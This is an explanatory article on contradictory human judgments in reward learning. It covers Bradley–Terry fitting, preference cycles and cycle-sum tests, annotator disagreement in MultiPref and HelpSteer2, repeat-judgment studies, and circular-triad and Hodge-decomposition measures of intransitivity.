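# Contradictory Human Judgments in Reward Learning: What to Do When No Reward Function Fits

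## What it means for judgments to fit no reward function

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called a value learner, infers what people want from their choices, ratings or demonstrations, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote down. Its best-known use is training chatbots, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A program uses those marks to fit a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome one number, higher meaning better. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well.

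Often no reward function explains the judgments, although most value learners assume that one does. People disagree and change their answers, and a group can have a preference cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any rewards the learner then assigns will contradict at least one judgment, but training continues anyway. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that the standard fitting procedure still produces a single best reward function, and a developer who looks only at the final scores will not see the problem.

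### From comparisons to a reward function

A comparison is one judgment that one of two options is better. To get from comparisons to numbers, a learner needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the two rewards, r(A) and r(B):

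P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two options with equal rewards each win half the time. An option that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 about 88%. The formula is simpler in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other:

ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) ) = r(A) − r(B)

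The log odds are just the gap between the rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no gap and so no prediction.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the Bradley–Terry formula to a model in which a random error shifts the felt value of each option every time a person judges, and the person picks whichever feels better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows exactly. The same person can therefore pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday without contradicting the model.

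A chatbot can produce far too many texts for anyone to score one at a time, so developers train a reward model, a network that estimates a reward function from human judgments. Usually it is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives the training rule in a few steps. The aim is to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry formula by exp(r(chosen)) turns the probability of a choice into 1 / (1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). Taking the logarithm lets the contributions of many choices add up, and flipping the sign makes smaller better. What remains is the loss for one comparison:

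loss = ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and the caution is justified because the loss pushes every chosen answer's score above the rejected answer's, even when no set of scores can satisfy all the comparisons.

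### The three-answer example

An invented example shows how they can fail. A user asks a chatbot how to invest $5,000. Answer A is a short recommendation, answer B is a long survey of the options, and answer C is a brief question about the user's goals. Thirty annotators each compare one pair of answers, with ten annotators assigned to each pair.

| Majority preference | Votes | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
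| A over B | 7–3 | 0.847 |
| B over C | 7–3 | 0.847 |
| C over A | 6–4 | 0.405 |

No annotator has contradicted themselves, since none judged more than one pair. Yet the majorities run in a circle. A reward function that agreed with all three would have to satisfy

r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A).

The left sides and the right sides both add up to r(A) + r(B) + r(C), so this total would have to be greater than itself. No three numbers can satisfy all the inequalities, so using a bigger network or training for longer would not help.

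The same votes also conflict in a simpler way. Seven people prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, so no reward function agrees with all ten. If every split vote counted as a contradiction, almost any large set of human feedback would be contradictory, and the term would be of little use. A learner can avoid this by keeping only the majority preference for each pair, or by treating the split as a probability, so that 7–3 means a 70% chance of preferring A. The two approaches require different tests of whether a reward function fits.

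### The no-cycle test for strict comparisons

Strict comparisons fit some reward function if and only if they contain no preference cycle. The addition above proves the "only if" half, because a cycle would require some reward to exceed itself.

For the other half, suppose that a finite set of options contains no cycle. Then at least one option is unbeaten. If we start at any option and keep moving to one that beats it, we must eventually either stop or return to an option we have already visited. Returning would mean a cycle, so we must stop, at an unbeaten option. We give that option the highest number and remove it, then repeat with the remaining options, using the next number down each time, until none are left. Each option is removed only after every option that beats it, so every winner has a higher number than its loser.

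Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the same result for majority preferences without ties. They require only that the majority's favorite in each pair get the higher reward, by any margin, so if this condition fails, no reward function fits, Bradley–Terry or otherwise. They also show that if every pair has a majority, a search for cycles only needs to check sets of three options. In any longer cycle, the majority preference between two non-adjacent options completes a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three. Checking only sets of three can miss cycles when some pairs were never compared. For example, four options can form a cycle in which nobody compared the non-adjacent options, so no three of them form a cycle.

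Economists have long used a test of this kind on shoppers. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that grew out of a 1967 theorem by Sydney Afriat. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the basket they bought. Afriat proved that a well-behaved utility function, the economist's counterpart of a reward function, explains a list of purchases exactly when the revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Strictness is essential because, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant function, which gives every basket the same number, explains any purchases. Similarly, if a value learner took "A over B" to mean only that A is no worse than B, equal rewards for all three investment answers would satisfy all three majorities but give no guidance on which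 answer is best.

### The cycle-sum test for choice probabilities

The no-cycle test ignores margins. Bradley–Terry constrains them: if A leads B by one gap and B leads C by another, A must lead C by the two gaps together. Choice probabilities therefore fit a Bradley–Terry reward exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, where a cycle now means any closed tour of compared pairs, whichever way the votes went. Write L(A,B) for the log odds of preferring A to B, so that L(B,A) is the same number with its sign flipped. For three options the condition is

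L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) = 0

Xing gives a short proof that applies when the comparisons connect all the options and every probability is strictly between 0 and 1. A 10–0 vote, read as a probability of 1, would need an infinite difference in reward. If a reward function fits, the sum around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)), which is zero. Longer loops cancel in the same way.

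Conversely, if every tour sums to zero, some reward function fits. To construct one, we give a base option reward 0 and give each other option the sum of the log odds along any path of comparisons from it to the base. The choice of path doesn't matter, because going out by one path and back by another is a closed tour, which sums to zero. For any compared pair A and B, one path from A to the base goes to B first, so r(A) = L(A,B) + r(B), as Bradley–Terry requires.

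In the three-answer example, the log odds sum to about 2.10 instead of zero. Based on the votes on the other two pairs, A should lead C by 1.69 and win about 84% of the time, but it won 40%. The example treats the vote shares as the true probabilities. With only ten votes per pair, chance alone could push the sum some way from zero, which matters when measuring real cycles.

Judgments can pass the no-cycle test and still fail this one. Xing describes three items whose true order is A, B, C, where annotators notice some differences more readily than others. Suppose the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. The majority prefers the better item in every pair, so there is no preference cycle. But the log odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, and a reward function requires them to sum to zero. If the three pairs come up equally often,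 the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, even though the majority correctly preferred A.

### When the permitted rewards are too few

Both tests allow the learner to assign any numbers as rewards. Many value learners are limited to far fewer reward functions, so judgments can fit none of them even when the judgments contain no cycle.

The reward is often restricted to a weighted sum of features. Suppose we keep only two judgments from the investment example, A over B and B over C, and the learner scores each answer as its word count times a weight w. If A has 50 words, B has 600 and C has 20, then A over B requires 50w > 600w, so w must be negative. But B over C requires 600w > 20w, so w must be positive. No value of w fits both judgments, even though the order A, B, C satisfies them.

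If we add a feature that is 1 when the answer recommends something and 0 when it does not, and give it its own weight, both comparisons can fit without anyone changing their mind. With a word weight of 0.01 and a recommendation weight of 6, A scores 6.5, B scores 6 and C scores 0.2. But if we include the majority preference for C over A again, the three majority preferences form a cycle, and no further feature of the answers can make them all fit.

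In general, each comparison divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. The remaining weights form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and the judgments fit the model when that region is not empty. In *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2006) studied the case where it is empty, in software that helps a decision maker sort alternatives into ordered categories. In their worked example, the decision maker places eleven alternatives, each evaluated on seven criteria, into five categories. The placements become seventeen linear inequalities on the criteria weights and a voting threshold, and no combination of weights and threshold satisfies them all. Yet the placements cannot contain a cycle, because the category numbers are themselves a score that reproduces every placement.

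Mousseau and colleagues say such a failure can mean either that the judgments contradict each other or that the model is not flexible enough for the way the person judges. They distinguish the two by how the person responds to seeing the conflict. Someone who made a misjudgment will acknowledge it and reconsider. If the person stands by every judgment, the analyst should change the model. Their algorithm for finding which judgments to relax is therefore meant for people who have already decided to keep the model. Using it before checking whether the model is at fault would risk changing sound judgments to fit a poor model.

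Neural reward models are less restricted than weighted sums of two features, but they also score a text from a list of features, so two answers with identical features get identical rewards. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the features fail to separate two of the answers, the model must predict an even split between them, although the actual vote was two to one. Richer features remove that error, but still no reward function fits, because the log odds around the cycle sum to 3 ln 2 (about 2.08), while differences in reward around a cycle must sum to zero.

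Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss, the part that perfect knowledge of the vote shares would remove, splits exactly into two parts, one from features too coarse to tell answers apart and the other from comparisons that no single score can reproduce. In their tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings, finer features reduced the first part but increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more flexible model therefore helps when the original is too narrow, but it can't resolve a cycle in the judgments.

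### Contradiction and ambiguity

The feasible reward set contains all the reward functions that satisfy the constraints from the feedback. A contradiction leaves this set empty. Ambiguity is the opposite problem, where many reward functions fit the judgments. For example, if people prefer A to B and B to C, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 fit, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Both reward functions give the same ranking, but they can lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Given a choice between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, a system that maximizes expected reward is indifferent under the first function but takes the toss under the second.

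Under the Bradley–Terry model, preference probabilities determine the difference in reward between any two options linked by comparisons, so reward functions that fit them can differ only by a constant added to the reward of every linked option. Zeng and colleagues set this constant by fixing the reward of one reference option in advance.

Ambiguity and contradiction call for different data. Comparing a new pair adds a constraint, which can only shrink the feasible set of reward functions. This helps when the set is too large but not when it is empty. More votes on a pair already compared may resolve a contradiction, because they can overturn that pair's majority. The same feedback can also be both ambiguous and contradictory, for instance if it includes the three investment answers and a fourth that nobody compared with anything.

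### Where contradictions arise

Contradictions can arise within one person, between people, and between kinds of feedback.

Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, observes that human preferences drift constantly and may shift while an annotator works through many examples, although the usual model treats those labels as independent. An annotator who compares A with B in the morning and C with A in the evening may be applying two standards, which can produce a cycle. A cycle can also form within five minutes, without drift, if someone attends to brevity in one pair and thoroughness in the next. A reward, as Lambert also notes, compresses many such dimensions into one number.

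A group's judgments can be contradictory even when each member's are consistent. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox. A third of the population ranks the options A, B, C, a third ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. A similar group reproduces the three-answer votes exactly. In this group, 40% of annotators want a quick decision and rank the answers A, B, C, 30% want to read up first and rank them B, C, A, and 30% want a conversation and rank them C, A, B. A then beats B with 70%, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 60%. No annotator in this group has circular preferences, but a group in which everyone did could produce the same votes.

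Different kinds of feedback can also conflict. Zeng and colleagues describe two that are standard in training language models: demonstrations, in which an expert writes a good answer, and comparisons. A reward function can be inferred from either kind. For demonstrations, this involves assuming that an expert is more likely to write answers with higher rewards. Ratings are another kind of feedback. Suppose a financial adviser demonstrates a reply to the $5,000 question by writing answer C, while other people rate all three answers out of five and give A the highest average. A reward function can fit the demonstration or the ratings, but not both if the demonstration counts as a strict choice of C over A. The conflict may be weaker than it looks, because the adviser may never have considered A. Inferring rewards from demonstrations requires knowing all the options the expert chose from, an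 assumption that Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation.

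## How often annotators disagree, and what they disagree about

Disagreements between annotators can't be counted in most public datasets of chatbot comparisons, because either only one person judged each pair of answers or the publishers merged several judgments into one label. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with the creators of two datasets to release every annotator's judgments, then studied the pairs on which annotators disagreed.

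### Counting the disagreements

MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, mostly to requests that real users sent to chatbots. Four annotators compared each pair, marking one answer as slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators per pair scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 rather than comparing the two directly. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

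They counted a pair as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this rule, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Among the pairs they set aside for testing, annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers in 74 of 500 from MultiPref and 69 of 576 from HelpSteer2.

Percentages like these depend on how many people judge each pair. Suppose the 7–3 vote for A over B in the three-answer example reflects the whole pool of annotators. Two people drawn at random from that pool will disagree 42% of the time. A group of three will have at least one dissenter 63% of the time, and a group of four 75% of the time. A dataset can therefore look more contentious just because more annotators judged each pair.

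Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two annotators, avoids this problem. It compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by luck, if each kept their usual mix of answers but gave them in random order:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If every pair in a dataset split annotators 7–3, and the majority's choice was listed first in half the pairs, two annotators would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa would be 0.16.

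Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers on the scale. MultiPref's scale has five steps, so a disagreement between its two extremes counts 16 times as much as one between neighboring steps. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected from random answers. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the annotators' weighted disagreement was 73% and 61%, respectively, of the amount expected from random answers.

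The higher figure for HelpSteer2 is a little surprising, because separate scores can produce less agreement than direct comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found this when it tried both methods on aesthetic judgments. With separate scores, annotators' averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Subtracting one score from another cancels an annotator's tendency to score high or low overall, but not a tendency to use the extremes. The gap between the two chatbot datasets probably comes from something other than the scoring method, such as the prompts or the choice of annotators.

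Both figures are in line with earlier ones. According to *DMoERM* (2024), annotators in language-model feedback projects from 2019 to 2023 were consistent only 60–75% of the time. With two options and no ties, that would be a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read random samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair can fall into several categories, so each column of the table adds up to about 160%.

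| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
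| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed things to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators also disagree about formatting (when to use lists and headings), technical level (how much the reader already knows), and aesthetic taste. In a typical disagreement about taste, both answers were recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

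Annotators can disagree about answers to an unclear request because each answer reflects a reasonable reading of it. When a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server's strengths in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The $5,000 question would also fit here, since answer A assumes the user wants a decision and answer C asks what the user wants.

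The two datasets differ most on refusals. In MultiPref, annotators split over whether a chatbot should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and whether it should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government. They also split over how to refuse, for example whether to correct a prejudiced question bluntly or gently. The HelpSteer2 sample contained no disagreements over safety refusals or over which of two refusals was better.

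The last row covers mistakes in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. One user wanted an efficient algorithm for finding a generator of a mathematical group, an element that can produce all the others. One answer proposed the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these counts that most disagreements come from individual predilections rather than error, and say that such factors influence over 75% of disagreements. If every pair in the sample had at least one cause, 86% of the MultiPref pairs and 76% of the HelpSteer2 pairs had only causes other than error, which fits the claim. But "predilections" covers more than taste, because an unclear request can divide people with identical tastes. Since a pair can have several causes, the share with at least one stylistic cause (length, formatting, aesthetic taste or technical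 level) could be anywhere from 38% to 82% in MultiPref, and from 44% to 100% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers assigned the causes themselves. When three of them labeled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The samples were also small. Even with 100 pairs, the 14% error share would have a margin of sampling error of about seven points either way.

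A bigger difficulty is that the text of two answers does not show why an annotator preferred one. The necklace answers differ in length, but a reader can't tell whether the annotator who picked the longer one likes detail or was barely paying attention. A careless vote on that pair would be counted as a disagreement about length and left out of the row for errors. Catching such votes requires having the same person judge the same pair again.

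### When the same person judges twice

Two different groups could produce the 7–3 vote for A over B. In one, 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B. In the other, everyone wavers and picks A 70% of the time. Two random members of either group will disagree 42% of the time, so a single round of votes looks the same. If everyone votes again, people in the divided group will all repeat their answers, while people in the wavering group will change theirs 42% of the time. More generally, if we treat each answer as an independent draw, the disagreement due to stable differences between people is the rate at which they disagree with each other minus the rate at which they disagree with themselves.

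Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators can come from individuals changing their own answers. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items for each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and labeled them again two weeks later. They disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time. Stable differences between people therefore account for only 7.5 points, less than a quarter of the total. The share is probably higher for chatbot answers, where taste matters more. The study also used items that other annotators had already disagreed on.

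People change their minds about chatbot answers too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). Even when they had first called an answer much better, they preferred it again only 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may not have been full reversals, since a switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate of these rates.

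In a much larger study of moral choices, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favored one patient, and less consistent when both patients had the same number of advantages. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier, smaller study with ten sessions, found that people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on controversial cases.

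The kidney figures look better than the chatbot figure partly because they measure how often people depart from their usual answer, rather than how often their answers differ between two occasions. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), which matches the rate in the chatbot study. Not all the change was random. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear direction.

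Numerical ratings can vary more than choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, for cases where someone had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 20% of 683 such cases, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Of the 44 large gaps that involved identical exchanges, the researchers attributed 25 to content like this, about which people have no real preference.

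They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts are. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100, the maximum, and a reworded version 0. Averaging the ratings does not simply remove this inconsistency, because the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Part of that difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything 100 will look consistent whatever the wording.

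Some disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found that one chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. Close calls matter too. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between two chatbot answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. Zhang and colleagues compared votes from different people, not repeated votes from the same person, so they cannot tell how many of the disagreements they trace to style would remain if the same people voted again. The answers people disagree about differ mainly in style, but this doesn't show that stable tastes cause most of the disagreement.

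### How reward models score divisive pairs

Disagreement between annotators, whatever its source, should make a reward model less confident. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once on majority labels and once on every individual vote. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher in held-out pairs.

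| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident on divisive pairs than on agreed ones. Majority labels discard the size of a split, so training treats a 7–3 vote like a unanimous one. Training on every vote lowered the models' confidence on all pairs but barely helped them distinguish divisive pairs from agreed ones. The networks did not learn to predict from the text alone which new pairs would divide people. The Bradley–Terry formula is not the cause, since it can represent a 7–3 split on a single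 pair. A chatbot trained on these networks' scores is rewarded as much for taking one side of a divisive question as for giving an answer that everyone likes.

Zhang and colleagues built a model that gives each answer a bell curve of rewards instead of a single number. The network predicts the curve's center and its width, which represents how much people's opinions of the answer vary. In the model, a vote between answers A and B depends on the difference between a random draw from A's curve and one from B's. A difference of less than 0.5 either way means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant preference. Training adjusts the curves so that the predicted share of each kind of vote is close to the actual share.

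The width lets the model represent disagreement among annotators. Suppose A scores 0.5 higher than B on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 95% of annotators will either call a tie or slightly prefer A. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 31% will significantly prefer A and 16% will significantly prefer B. To flag divisive pairs, the researchers look for wide curves whose centers are close together.

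AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector identifies divisive pairs. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random divisive pair as more likely to be divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A standard reward model can be used as a detector by treating a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement. On MultiPref, that method scored 0.458 with majority labels, slightly worse than guessing. The bell-curve model scored 0.615 and predicted which answer an annotator preferred as well as the standard model did (66%). An earlier method of this kind, distributional preference learning, scored 0.549 but predicted annotators' choices only 53% of the time. On HelpSteer2, the best detector was a model that predicts how likely each score from 1 to 5 is and flags answers likely to receive both 1s and 5s.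 It scored 0.648, against about 0.49 for the standard models. Despite these gains, a detector with an AUROC of 0.615 still ranks a divisive pair below an agreed one almost four times in ten.

The same problem appears when a language model takes the annotator's place. A model given a widely used judging prompt declared a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When a request was unclear, a model judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked the user to clarify 6.94. A judge like this would probably mark down answer C in the three-answer example, although six of the ten annotators who compared C with A preferred C.

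### Datasets with individual labels

Detecting divisive pairs requires data that keep each person's vote, and such data are still scarce. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) urged researchers to publish individual labels, even if only for a small part of each dataset. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes that very few open models come with fully open human preference data, and names the HelpSteer series as the best example. Yet even HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so it understated how often annotators disagreed. The full set of votes is now available, as it is for MultiPref.

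Newer projects collect more votes per item. PluriHarms (2026) has ratings from 100 people, and in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) 100 annotators each judged the same 400 pairs of answers. The standard error of a 70% share is about 5 percentage points with 100 votes, but 23 points with MultiPref's four, which is too large to tell a 70–30 split from an even one.

Repeat judgments, where the same person judges the same item more than once, are even rarer. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes adding duplicate items to ordinary annotation work as a quality check. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on robots that act on people's preferences, has every participant answer the same 20 scenarios twice and gives more weight to those whose answers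 are consistent.

A preference cycle involves at least three answers to the same prompt. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, annotators judge two answers to each prompt, so more votes on the same pairs would not reveal a cycle.

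## How preference cycles are measured, and how common they are

Most datasets of chatbot comparisons have only two answers per prompt, so the evidence on preference cycles comes mainly from people choosing between gambles, votes comparing one chatbot with another, and AI models that judge every pair in a set.

### Counting circular triads

In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the classic measure, which counts circular triads. A circular triad is a set of three options in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The measure applies when a judge has picked a winner from every pair of options. The three comparisons in a triad can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so a judge who flips a coin for every comparison will make a quarter of all triads circular on average.

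A list of 100 options contains 161,700 triads, but there is no need to check each one. In a triad that is not circular, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with s wins plays that role in s(s − 1)/2 triads. Adding these up over all the options gives the number of triads that are not circular, so for n options

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of s(s − 1)/2

Suppose we add a fourth answer, D, to the three-answer example, and D loses to the other three. A, B and C then have two wins each, and D has none. Only one of the four triads, the original A, B and C, is circular.

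Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest number possible. For n options, that maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. The three investment answers alone score 0, because their only triad is circular. Adding D raises the coefficient to 0.5, because there is still one circular triad but four options can have two.

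Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show that the coefficient depends on the length of the list as well as on the share of circular triads. By their formula, a judge who flips coins scores 0.75 on average with three options, 0.5 with four and 0.09 with thirty. With four options, a score of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing, but with thirty it is much better. The share of circular triads is easier to interpret because guessing averages 25% at any length.

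### Splitting the log odds into scores and cycles

A circular triad counts the same whether its majorities are 51% or 99%. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduces a measure that uses the margins. It treats the options as points in a network and the preferences as flows between them. The Hodge decomposition, a tool from geometry, then splits the flows into a part that scores can explain and a remainder that runs in loops.

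Applied to log odds, the method looks for the scores whose gaps come closest to the observed values. It minimizes the sum, over all compared pairs, of

(L(A,B) − (r(A) − r(B)))²

and can give more weight to pairs with more votes. What the scores fail to reproduce is the cyclic component. If every pair has the same number of votes, each score is simply the sum of the option's log odds against the others, divided by the number of options. In the three-answer example, A scores (0.847 − 0.405)/3 = 0.147, B scores 0 and C scores −0.147.

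| Pair | Observed log odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| B over C | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 |

The cyclic component is 0.700 on every pair, a third of the cycle sum of 2.10. Summed over all pairs, the squares of the cyclic component and the part explained by scores add up to the squared log odds. That total is 1.60, of which 1.47, or about 92%, is cyclic. The scores explain the other 8%. They imply that A beats C 57% of the time, though A won only 40% of the votes against C. Standard Bradley–Terry training minimizes a different loss but gives similar scores (0.134, 0 and −0.134).

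Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also split the remainder into local loops, which run through sets of three options, and global loops, which run through longer chains. In their example, a large group of gourmets can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first. The cycles are then local, and the ranking is reliable for items far apart in the order but not for items close together. Global loops require missing comparisons, as in the four-option cycle described earlier, where nobody compared the non-adjacent options. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that when every pair is compared, the whole cyclic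 component comes from sets of three.

### A cyclic component without a majority cycle

Judgments can break the Bradley–Terry rule even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* shows how large the cyclic component must be to create a majority cycle by adding one to evenly spaced scores. Suppose A's score is 1 above B's, and B's is 1 above C's. Now add 1 to the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. The log odds become 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C, so the majority still prefers A to C.

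The majorities still agree on the order A, B, C. A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time. Given the first two rates, Bradley–Terry would require A to beat C 98% of the time. A third of the squared log odds is cyclic. The majorities form a cycle only if the loop added to the log odds is larger than 2. With three options and the same number of votes on each pair, up to two-thirds of the squared log odds can be cyclic before a majority cycle becomes unavoidable.

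Okahara and colleagues list three conditions weaker than Bradley–Terry. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. The moderate version requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the lower of the other two win rates, and the strong version requires it to be at least as high as the higher one. Bradley–Terry rewards satisfy all three, but the example above satisfies only the weak one. A researcher who reports that preferences "violate transitivity" may therefore mean anything from a majority cycle to a margin smaller than the strong version requires.

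### Testing a cycle against chance

Even if Bradley–Terry were right, the cycle sum from a limited number of votes would almost never be exactly zero. When a share p of n votes goes to one option, the standard error of the log odds is roughly the square root of 1/(n × p × (1 − p)). With ten votes per pair, that is 0.69 for each 7–3 split and 0.65 for the 6–4 split. The standard error of the cycle sum is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.17. The observed sum of 2.10 is about 1.8 standard errors from zero. Chance would produce a sum at least that far from zero about 7% of the time, so ten votes per pair leave real doubt. With a hundred votes per pair in the same proportions, the sum would be 5.7 standard errors from zero, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation.

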